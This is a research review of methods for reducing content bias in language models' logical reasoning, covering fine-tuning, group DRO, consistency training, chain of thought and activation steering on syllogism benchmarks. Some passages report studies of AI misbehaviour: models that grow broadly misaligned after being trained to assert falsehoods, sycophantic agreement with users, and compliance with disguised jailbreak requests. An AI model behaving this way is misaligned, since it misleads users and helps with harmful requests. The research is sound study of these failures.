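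False facts can also be hard to remove. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* reports that when injected facts conflicted with common knowledge, models remembered them for tens of thousands of further training steps.

A more serious risk is that a model trained to assert things it disbelieves may behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. It had learned to state wrong answers, but it still gave the true answers higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

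Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then compared two ways of teaching the same false fact. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the fact, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment increased with how strongly the model still represented the true fact (correlation 0.96). This fits the researchers' explanation that the misalignment comes from asserting what the model does not believe, although the two sets also differed in wording.

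Counterfactual reasoning examples need not create this conflict. A model can know that Lego does not own Toyota and still agree that Lego would own Toyota if it had bought the company. The risk may be greater if the training answer leaves out the "if" and states only the false conclusion. Cheng, Wang and Steedman, following the earlier study, avoid this by using examples that ask whether an if–then statement is true and answer that the premise does or does not entail the hypothesis.

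## Can the training objective make content stop counting?

Researchers can also change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, while leaving the examples and the model's beliefs alone. The usual objective, or loss, depends only on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. If plausibility helps the model find that answer, the loss falls, and nothing discourages the model from relying on plausibility.

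Besides correct answers, a training objective can require equal performance on different groups of arguments, such as the four combinations of validity and plausibility. It can also require equal average confidence on plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, or the same answer when only an argument's content or wording changes. A model can meet the weaker of these requirements while plausibility still affects its judgements.

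### Equal averages, independence and unchanged answers

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability of being valid to every valid argument with a plausible conclusion. For valid arguments with implausible conclusions, it assigns 95% to half of them and 45% to the other half. Both groups average 70%, so a penalty on the difference between averages is zero. But if the model answers "valid" whenever the probability is above 50%, it accepts all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions and only half of those with implausible ones.

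Independence is a stronger requirement. A model's judgements are independent of plausibility given validity if, among arguments of the same validity, the probabilities it assigns have the same distribution for plausible and implausible ones, not just the same average.

Even then, content can change individual answers. For example, a model might judge 100 valid arguments, each written once with plausible content and once with implausible content. It might wrongly reject the plausible version of 20 arguments and the implausible version of 20 others. It would then accept 80% of each set, so its answers would be statistically independent of plausibility, but swapping the content would change its answer on 40 of the 100 arguments.

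Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a demand that rules this out. Write X(z) for the text as it would be if some feature Z, here plausibility, had the value z and everything else stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the model's prediction, f, stays the same whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, with exceptions of probability zero. They proved that invariance implies certain kinds of independence, but independence doesn't imply invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, went further and proved that independence alone puts no limit on how often the answer changes.

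A model's accuracy limits how often swapping the content can change its answers. If the model has the same error rate e, below one half, on plausible and implausible versions of valid arguments, the swap can change at most a share 2e of its answers. That is 40% at 80% accuracy and 2% at 99%. For a very accurate model, independence and invariance are therefore almost the same on the arguments tested, though they could differ on harder ones.

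The right kind of independence depends on how the data arose. When someone writes a text to fit a label, such as an argument meant to be valid but implausible, Veitch and colleagues' theorem requires independence among texts with the same label. In some other settings, it requires independence overall. Overall independence would be wrong for the skewed training data in the earlier worked example, where 90% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments had plausible conclusions. In that data, 64% of the plausible arguments are valid but only 17% of the implausible ones, so a perfect judge would call plausible arguments valid much more often, and penalizing that difference would push it towards mistakes.

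Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on product reviews. In one experiment, they added a meaningless marker, correlated with the rating, to the words "the" and "a". Changing the marker flipped 1.4% of the model's predictions with the penalty that matched how the data arose, and at best 2.8% with the mismatched penalty. A strong mismatched penalty also reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the irrelevant feature. On the inference dataset MNLI, a matching penalty that was too strong made the model give the same answer to everything. A constant answer fully satisfies an invariance penalty, so the penalty is useful only if training also rewards accuracy.

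Veitch and colleagues used independence because counterfactual versions of most texts are hard to produce. For example, it is hard to change a review's sentiment without changing anything else. Syllogisms are an exception, because a program can replace the nouns and keep the form. Researchers can therefore train a model to give the same answer when the nouns change, or test whether it does, without using independence as a substitute.

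### Giving more weight to the weakest group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss on the group where it currently does worst, instead of its average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on MNLI, where contradictions often contain words such as "never". Each of the six groups combined one of the three labels with the presence or absence of such words.

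Group DRO barely helped at first, raising worst-group accuracy from 65.7% with ordinary training to 66.4%. Both models had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so no group had a high loss to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

The smallest of their groups had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so it carried little weight in ordinary training. The four cells of the SemEval training set are nearly equal in size, so ordinary training already gives them about equal weight, which leaves less for group DRO to correct.

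### The HABIB_TAZ system

HABIB_TAZ, Shaikh and colleagues' entry for the 2026 competition, combines group DRO, a penalty on unequal confidence and a requirement for consistent answers. It achieved perfect scores on three of the four subtasks. It uses versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small model that classifies text instead of generating it.

The team also used a program based on the 256 traditional patterns of syllogism to expand the training data from 960 arguments to 23,524 for the first subtask and 388,992 for the third. The program built plausible arguments with nouns from chains such as car, vehicle and artifact, and implausible ones with unrelated nouns. It also produced arguments with symbols or gibberish.

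The objective has three terms:

L = L_DRO + λL_bias + γL_KL

L_DRO is a weighted average of the losses on six groups, namely the four cells and two groups of symbolic arguments. After each step, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights. Groups with higher losses therefore count for more in the next step. λ and η are zero during the first pass through the data, so the model learns some logic before they take effect.

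L_bias imitates the competition's total content effect but replaces accuracy with confidence. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, whereas confidence changes smoothly, so gradient descent can use it. Write C for the model's average confidence in a cell, with the same symbols for the cells as before:

cross = ½ [ |C(v+, p+) − C(v+, p−)| + |C(v−, p+) − C(v−, p−)| ]

intra = ½ [ |C(v+, p+) − C(v−, p+)| + |C(v+, p−) − C(v−, p−)| ]

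L_bias = ½ (cross + intra)

The penalty for a perfect model depends on what "confidence" (C) means. If C is the probability of the right answer, a perfect model has a confidence of 1 in every cell and receives no penalty. If C is the probability of "valid", a perfect model has a confidence of 1 on valid arguments and 0 on invalid ones. The cross part is the same under both readings, but under the second the intra part reaches its maximum of 1, so the objective penalizes the model for telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

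This penalty would be large. Take a model without content bias that gives the right answer a probability q, between ½ and 1, on every argument. Its ordinary loss is −ln q. If C is the probability of "valid", the cross part is 0 and the intra part is 2q − 1. Leaving out the consistency term, the total loss is

L = −ln q + λ(q − ½)

and its slope is λ − 1/q. Shaikh and colleagues set the maximum λ at 2 for the first two subtasks. At that value, the slope is positive for every q above ½, so training would push the model back towards guessing.

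The paper describes C only as "sigmoid confidence scores", which could mean either probability. Its explanation that the penalty keeps the model certain "regardless of real-world plausibility" suggests that C is the probability of the right answer. The system's perfect accuracy also suggests this, but not conclusively, because training may have stopped before λ reached its maximum. Anyone reusing the penalty should define C as the probability of the right answer or leave out the intra part.

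L_KL compares the model's answers to a simple and a complex phrasing of the same argument. "All A are B" might become "If something is A, then it is B". The term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ P_simple(y) ln [P_simple(y) / P_complex(y)]

The sum covers the two answers, "valid" and "invalid", and is zero when both phrasings get the same probabilities.

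Both phrasings have the same content, so the existing term doesn't penalize a model that accepts a believable but invalid argument in both. A term aimed directly at content bias would compare arguments with the same form but different nouns, which the team's program could also generate. The existing term may still reduce the bias indirectly if it helps the model recognize the form of awkwardly worded arguments, since the model would then be less likely to judge them by plausibility.

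### How much of the success came from the objective?

On the first subtask, the model trained on the synthetic data without any extra terms in the objective scored 100% with no content effect. Every version with extra terms did the same, so the result can't be attributed to them. The system in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also achieved a perfect score without such an objective. It converts each syllogism to its traditional form and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms.

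The other subtasks are more informative. The table below shows error counts calculated from the reported accuracies, which are consistent with tests of 190 arguments for the second subtask and 192 for the third and fourth. The last column gives the content effect that an unbiased system with the same accuracy would show on average. It uses the formula from Kartáč and colleagues, which is rough when there are very few errors.

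| Subtask and version | Errors | Total content effect | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no extra terms | 2 | 2.13 | 1.7 |
| 2, bias penalty | 3 | 3.19 | 2.0 |
| 2, group DRO and bias penalty | 4 | 4.26 | 2.4 |
| 2, all three terms | 1 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2, all three terms, larger model | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 3, no extra terms | 17 | 8.29 | 4.6 |
| 3, bias penalty | 2 | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 3, bias penalty and HANS data | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
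| 4, no extra terms | 27 | 7.22 | 5.7 |
| 4, bias penalty | 30 | 8.24 | 5.9 |
| 4, all three terms | 23 | 4.99 | 5.3 |

On the second subtask, the bias penalty alone raised the content effect from 2.13 to 3.19. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that aggressive optimisation had degraded the model, but the increase comes from one more wrong answer. The improvement with all three terms is just as small. Only a larger model got a perfect score, and using one again changes something other than the objective.

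The best evidence for the bias penalty comes from the third subtask, where the penalty cut errors from 17 to 2. That drop is too large to explain by luck with the test questions, but the team reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of it could be due to chance in training.

It is also unclear whether the penalty reduced the influence of plausibility. With only two errors in 192 answers, the total content effect can't exceed 2.1, so it had to fall sharply once accuracy rose. The penalty may have made the model rely less on plausibility or improved its logic in the weaker cells. The accuracies in the four cells would help to separate these explanations, but Shaikh and colleagues report only the totals. Adding HANS, a dataset designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words, eliminated the last two errors with or without group DRO.

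On the fourth subtask, the bias penalty alone again did slightly worse than no extra terms. All three terms together did best, even though the KL term's computational demands limited training to about 4% of the data. But none of the content effects on this subtask is far above the average expected by chance.

The KL term does seem to reduce the accuracy a model loses when a test isn't in English. When the team translated the fourth test into English, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.1% for the model with only the bias penalty, but only from 88.0% to 89.1% for the model with all three terms.

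A clearer experiment would train models on the original 960 arguments and on the synthetic data, with and without the extra terms, using several seeds for each combination. If the terms helped only on the original data, good synthetic data would substitute for them.

### The ranking score

The competition combined accuracy and bias in one score. If T is the total content effect in percentage points, then

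score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + T)]

At 99% accuracy, the score is 99 if T is 0, but about 58 if T is 1, 47 if T is 2 and 35 if T is 5. The first point of measured bias therefore lowers the score far more than any later point.

Li and colleagues report that a strong commercial model reached 99.48% accuracy on the first subtask, with a T of 1.06, but scored only 57.68. Its only error was on an argument that their own fine-tuned model got right, and substituting that model's answer raised the score by about 42 points, to 100. By the same formula, a system that was right on exactly 57.68% of the arguments in every cell would have tied with the commercial model, although such an even result would be very unlikely on a real test.

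Kartáč and colleagues criticise the score for magnifying isolated errors. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy should get less than half the score of a perfect one, because its few errors will rarely be spread evenly. A larger test reduces the problem, but in their simulation with 1,000 arguments, one wrong answer still lowered the score by more than 15 points. Near the top of the ranking, the score therefore mostly reflects whether a system made zero, one or two errors.

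A score like this gives teams a strong reason to train on it directly, and HABIB_TAZ's bias penalty is nearly a copy of T. The team applied the penalty to training arguments, so a low T on new arguments is still a real result. But a model can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident in the cells where it does well, without improving in the others. It can also do well on both the penalty and T even though swapping the content changes individual answers, as in the example with 100 arguments. For a model trained on averages, a better check would be to swap the nouns in each argument and count how many answers change.

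### Consistency training

For other biases, researchers have trained models more directly to keep their answers unchanged when a source of bias is added. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, began with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its answers, half of them with written reasoning. They then added a remark from the user suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to respond as it had without the remark. This method requires no correct answers, because the model's own responses are the training targets.

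They measured bias as the increase in how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt favoured it. For answer order and the question "Are you sure?", they instead measured how often the model changed its answer. A control model received the same amount of further training on its own answers to ordinary questions. The results are averaged over eight training runs and include biases absent from the training data.

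| Source of bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

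The reduction transferred to most of the other biases. The untrained biases fell by 16 points on average, but they also fell by 5 in the control, so about 11 points are due to consistency training. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 61.5%, close to the control's 61.1% and slightly below the original model's 62.9%.

Training had little effect when the prompt contained a flawed argument that the model could copy. Its effect on bias from answer order was no greater than the control's. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to reduce because there is no added text for the model to ignore. The training also did not make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

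Consistency training is hard to apply to belief bias, which was not among the nine biases tested. Deleting a user's suggestion leaves the original question, but deleting the content of a syllogism leaves no argument. The nearest equivalent would be to replace the content with pseudo-words. Researchers could record the model's judgement of that version and train it to give the same judgement when the argument has real words. This would work only if the model judged the pseudo-word version well. In the 2022 study, Chinchilla accepted nearly every syllogism with pseudo-words, so consistency training would have taught it to accept nearly every syllogism with real words too.

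Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that acts on a model's internal activations. For each question, they recorded the original model's activations without the user's suggestion. They then trained the model to produce similar activations when the suggestion was present, by minimising the average of

‖h(with suggestion) − h₀(without suggestion)‖²

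over the network's layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share. Here h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model.

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well in Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they changed the models differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same outputs with and without the suggestion, its activations in the two cases moved further apart. Training the activations to match barely reduced the loss on the outputs. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped processing an irrelevant suggestion, which may affect its internal processing even more than before. However, the larger distance between activations doesn't show that the suggestion still influences the answer.

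The methods also differed on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks after output training, compared with 38.1% after activation training. But after output training it answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after activation training. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training may teach a model to ignore too much, and can make it consistently wrong if its original answers are bad. To avoid the second problem, their jailbreak data included only requests that the model had refused when they were not disguised.

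For syllogisms, activation training could compare the model's activations on the real-word and pseudo-word versions at the words they share after the argument, such as "Is this argument valid?" The model would then have to be in a similar state just before answering, as well as give the same answer, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

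## Does step-by-step reasoning remove the bias or override it?

Most of the interventions so far change a model's weights. A way to reduce content bias without retraining is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave ten open-weight models the same syllogisms twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for a chain of thought. The average CE was 0.234 with direct answers and 0.053 with chains of thought.

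As before, a lower CE could mean that plausibility stopped influencing the models, or only that a clearer logical form outweighed it. The remaining errors help distinguish these explanations. Plausibility and validity conflicted in 207 of the 384 test arguments. The table gives each model's errors, calculated from its reported accuracies, with errors on those 207 arguments in brackets.

| Model | CE, direct answer | CE, chain of thought | Errors, direct answer | Errors, chain of thought |
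|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 92 (85) | 38 (33) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 82 (75) | 22 (19) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 75 (73) | 23 (22) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 76 (58) | 7 (4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 56 (50) | 14 (9) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 50 (45) | 6 (5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 37 (26) | 16 (14) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 79 (62) | 42 (31) |
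| Gemma-3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 56 (42) | 23 (12) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 51 (44) | 11 (8) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different chain-of-thought scores for two models, 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 for Qwen3-14B, although the accuracies printed beside the Qwen3-14B score give 0.018. The chain-of-thought count for Qwen3-4B is probably too low, because the model's percentages imply that many of its answers were unusable.

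Written reasoning cut total errors from 654 to 202. Conflicting arguments make up about 54% of the test, so they should have accounted for about 54% of the remaining errors if plausibility had stopped mattering. They accounted for 78%, compared with 86% for direct answers. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-32B, which made less than a third as many errors with a chain of thought, but 22 of the remaining 23 still matched what belief would predict.

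Gemma-3-12B is the model most likely to have lost its bias, because its remaining errors split almost evenly. Qwen3-14B made too few errors to judge. Qwen3-32B's errors fell by more than half, but its CE barely changed because the error rate fell by about as much on the other arguments as on the conflicting ones.

Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will produce any. With two other wordings of the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered straight away, and its average CE over the three wordings was 0.226.

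### How newer models do

The strongest models of 2025 rarely got short syllogisms wrong. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models, and six were right more than 95% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 99.6%. The study measured belief bias as accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on those where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B had biases of only 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi-K2, both about 96% accurate, had biases of 7.9 and 7.5 points.

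The study also replaced the nouns in each argument with nonsense words. The answer stayed the same 99.2% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92.1% of the time for DeepSeek V3.1. This check is close to the noun-swapping test, which averages can't replace. However, a model can pass it by always giving the same answer. Llama 3.2 3B was also consistent 92.1% of the time, but it got only 59.2% of the arguments right.

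In one pair of results, reasoning training seems to make the bias much worse. The ordinary version of Qwen3-Next 80B had a belief bias of −7.9 points, while the "thinking" version, which writes long reasoning before it answers, had a bias of +28.0 points.

The mix of test items explains this better than belief does. The study counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and its totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where belief and logic agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a measured belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored content. The thinking version rejected 57% of the valid arguments and accepted almost none of the invalid ones. If it did this regardless of content, its measured bias would be about 30 points, slightly more than the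 actual 28.0. The same imbalance weakens the study's finding that more accurate models are less biased.

The study also found no significant benefit from a chain-of-thought prompt, but that prompt still told the models to respond with exactly one word, so models that don't reason by default had nowhere to write their reasoning.

Developers have released stronger models since, but a model that gets over 99% of short syllogisms right makes too few errors for this kind of test to reveal a bias.

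### Training a model to reason

Prompting a model to reason uses abilities it already has, whereas developers of "reasoning models" train them to produce long chains of thought, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, where believable but wrong answers get no reward, so it could plausibly weaken content bias.

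*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of two models, OLMo 3.1 32B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, with each pair trained from the same base. The 200 test problems followed ten patterns of inference, including some on which formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. In classical logic, for example, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Few people would accept this inference, but the reasoning models almost always did.

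When prompted for a chain of thought, the ordinary versions often stayed closer to everyday judgement. One sample response shows how content can get into the written reasoning. The Qwen model rejected the argument that if one is obliged to recycle plastic, one is obliged to recycle it or incinerate it at home. The argument is valid in standard logics of obligation, but the model rejected it, giving as one reason that burning plastic at home is bad for health and the environment.

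So reasoning training seems to make models rely more on logical form, while a prompted chain of thought may still let plausibility influence the answer. But the disagreements in these problems are mostly about what "if" and "or" mean, not about whether a conclusion is true. The two versions of each model also differ in more than one stage of training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to measure accuracy on all four combinations of validity and plausibility immediately before and after that stage.

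Results are less consistent for a related bias, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models general rules about invented things and asked whether a hypothesis held. They then added new facts one at a time, repeating the question after each. The bias gap is a model's accuracy after facts that support its current answer minus its accuracy after facts that should overturn it. Because all the names were invented, the models had no outside beliefs to favour, only their own earlier answers.

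On one type of problem, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.670 with its thinking mode off and 0.008 with it on, using the same weights. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 0.67 on the same problems. It correctly classified a fact as weakening the hypothesis 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. A reasoning model can evidently identify the relevant evidence without changing its conclusion.

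### Teaching a debiased procedure

Reasoning can also improve results while a bias stays in place or grows. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used a game that Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes more triples to learn whether they fit it. People tend to propose triples that fit their own guess, and these tests often can't reveal that the guess is too narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of triples a model proposed that didn't fit its current guess by the number that did, so a low ratio means a strong confirmation bias.

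| Model | Games solved, thinking off | Games solved, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three models solved more games with thinking on, even though they tested their guesses less critically. Their testing changed when a separate instruction told them to pick a property of the previous triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. With this instruction and thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 61% of games and its ratio rose to 0.54.

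Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the habit permanent through distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, or its own outputs under better conditions. They recorded 72,000 turns, including the reasoning, in which a model chose a triple under the special instruction. They trained a model to produce those turns when given the same games with the ordinary prompt.

On rules that had not appeared in training, the models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The largest gain came when Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B, which almost tripled the smaller model's success rate and more than doubled its ratio.

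The habit partly carried over to other tasks. The distilled models got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, though not as good as they were with an explicit instruction. Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting itself in mathematics. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, up from 33%. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to be significant.

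The main distillation set-ups don't include a model trained on its own ordinary games, so practice alone may account for part of the improvement, though it less easily explains the transfer to mathematics.

The same method could work for content bias. A model could be told to replace the nouns with letters before judging an argument, then trained to reason that way without the instruction. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) applied distillation and structured reasoning prompts to the competition's syllogisms in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. How much distillation can achieve depends on whether the copied reasoning removes the bias or only overrides it. If it only overrides the bias, as most of the errors in the first table suggest, the student model will probably learn to do the same.

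### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Behaviour alone can't settle whether plausibility still influences a model that answers correctly, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked at the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They recorded them at the last token before the answer, for two tasks. In one, the model judged whether syllogisms were valid. In the other, it judged whether 1,056 separate conclusions were true. For each layer they then computed

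v(validity) = μ("valid") − μ("invalid")

v(plausibility) = μ("true") − μ("false")

where μ is the average activation over all the items to which the model gave that answer. They grouped items by the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

A difference between averages might be only a by-product, so a further experiment tested whether the vectors control the answers. The validity vector was added to a model's activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted when it was about to answer "valid". This changed almost nothing in the early layers but flipped nearly every answer in some late layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth.

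They then compared the directions of the two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In layers where steering flipped more than 75% of answers, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for their two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. As controls, they built vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another, using the same nouns as the syllogisms. The similarity of these vectors to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

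The vectors are also partly interchangeable. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector flipped judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

Part of this might be because the shared direction represents readiness to say something approving, since the last token comes immediately before the answer and "valid" and "true" are similar in meaning. Pushing a model along that direction would then flip either kind of answer, even if plausibility played no part in the logic. The harmlessness control is some evidence against this, since "harmless" is also a favourable verdict, but "harmless" is further in meaning from "valid" than "true" is.

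If the overlap has something to do with content bias, models with more of it should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues checked this with a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, which gave approximately

CE = −0.260 + 0.188 × D + 0.557 × S

where D is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a chain of thought, and S is the similarity of the two vectors. The equation also allowed each model its own baseline, but these hardly differed. The coefficient of 0.557 is significant (p = 0.017), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014. A rise of 0.1 in similarity therefore goes with a rise of about 0.06 in CE, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. The 57 combinations come from only ten models in three families, so I would not lean on the exact size.

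In this equation, the prompt affects CE more than similarity does. Switching from chain-of-thought to direct-answer prompts raises CE as much as a 0.34 increase in similarity would, and 0.34 is twice the full range of similarity found in the two main models.

### What stays the same under chain of thought

Chain of thought sharply reduced the bias in those two models, from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, according to the main text. But across all ten models, the similarity of the vectors did not differ significantly between the two ways of prompting (p = 0.625). The plausibility vector could still flip judgements of validity after a chain of thought.

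This result would be expected if written reasoning overrides the bias. In the earlier worked example, a stronger form cue outweighs plausibility without changing how much plausibility counts. Bertolazzi and colleagues' plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations are consistent with this explanation. With direct answers, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small shift could move them across it. With a chain of thought, the two groups were tighter and further apart.

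However, although the test detected no difference (p = 0.625), this doesn't show that there is none. The test also treated the two sets of similarities as separate groups, even though they came from the same models. Comparing each model with itself would have been more sensitive.

The larger problem, which Bertolazzi and colleagues raise themselves, is that they examined only the last token. A model that answers directly has to finish its reasoning by that point, but one that writes a chain of thought may have done most of its reasoning hundreds of tokens earlier and have little left to do except state the verdict. The directions for "valid" and "true" could then overlap at the end even if plausibility had played no part in the reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest following both vectors through the whole response, which could show whether plausibility enters when the model restates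 the premises, when it draws the conclusion, or not at all.

Cross-steering doesn't solve this problem. It shows that an artificial intervention can change the final answer, but not that the model's own assessment of the conclusion has the same effect in normal use. For Qwen2.5-32B, the 22 errors out of 23 are better evidence that it does.

### Steering without retraining

Steering does not change a model's weights, so if it reduces the bias, the model must already contain the information it needs to judge arguments by their form. The bias must then arise at least partly from how the later layers use that information.

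Bertolazzi and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all the plausibility questions from the average over all the validity questions. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the models' activations while the models gave direct answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect (CE) fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. Steering left nearly as many errors as before but spread them more evenly between problems where belief and logic agree and problems where they conflict, whereas chain of thought eliminated most of the errors and left the rest on the conflict problems.

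In Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but it also gives 96.70% as the model's accuracy with a chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be an error.

An even spread of errors could have a cause other than removal of the bias. The method adds the same vector to every argument. In the simple model from the earlier sections, that would change only how readily the language model answers "valid" overall. A strong push towards "invalid" would stop it from accepting believable invalid arguments, but would also make it reject more valid arguments, both believable and unbelievable. CE would fall because wrong "invalid" answers had replaced errors driven by belief. Real networks are not linear, so the vector may do more than this, and the accuracies in the four cells would show whether it does. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose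 the layer for each model by comparing results across layers, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Other steering results suggest that the concern is justified. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 2,400 training syllogisms to compute a steering vector, subtracting the average activation behind wrong answers from the average behind right ones. They then added this vector at various strengths. Negative strengths generally made models more accurate on valid arguments, and positive strengths made them more accurate on invalid arguments. Adding a fixed vector therefore largely changed how readily the model said "valid".

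Steering helped some models substantially. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 58.17% to 73.56% and cut its content effect from 44.04 to 6.35 points. But a preference for one answer also affects this measure of content effect, as it does SemEval's, so the score would fall even if steering only corrected that preference. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, no fixed steering setting did better than no steering.

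Valentino and colleagues therefore adjust the steering separately for each argument. Their method compares the model's activations with stored activations from training arguments whose validity is known. It uses the most similar ones to predict whether the new argument is valid, then steers the model towards that answer. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04.

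The model's activations may have carried better information about validity than its answers did. If so, the bias arises partly after the model represents an argument's logical form but before it gives an answer. Simple classifiers trained on the activations suggest a similar location, since they identified both validity and plausibility most accurately about three quarters of the way through the network.

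However, the vote is a validity classifier that has learned from correct answers. The test arguments came from the same set of logical schemes as the training arguments, so the vote may work by recognising familiar templates. A better test would hold back some schemes from training. Fixed steering vectors had mixed results on other problems. On a set of multi-step deductions, they raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 62.2% to 52.2%.

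A newer method, described in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), tries to remove content from the model's activations using small added networks called Abstractors. An Abstractor takes the activations for "All flowers need water" and predicts what they would have been for "All X need Y". The method then steers the model towards that prediction. Because the target differs for each sentence, the method can do more than make one answer more likely.

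### A circuit for syllogisms

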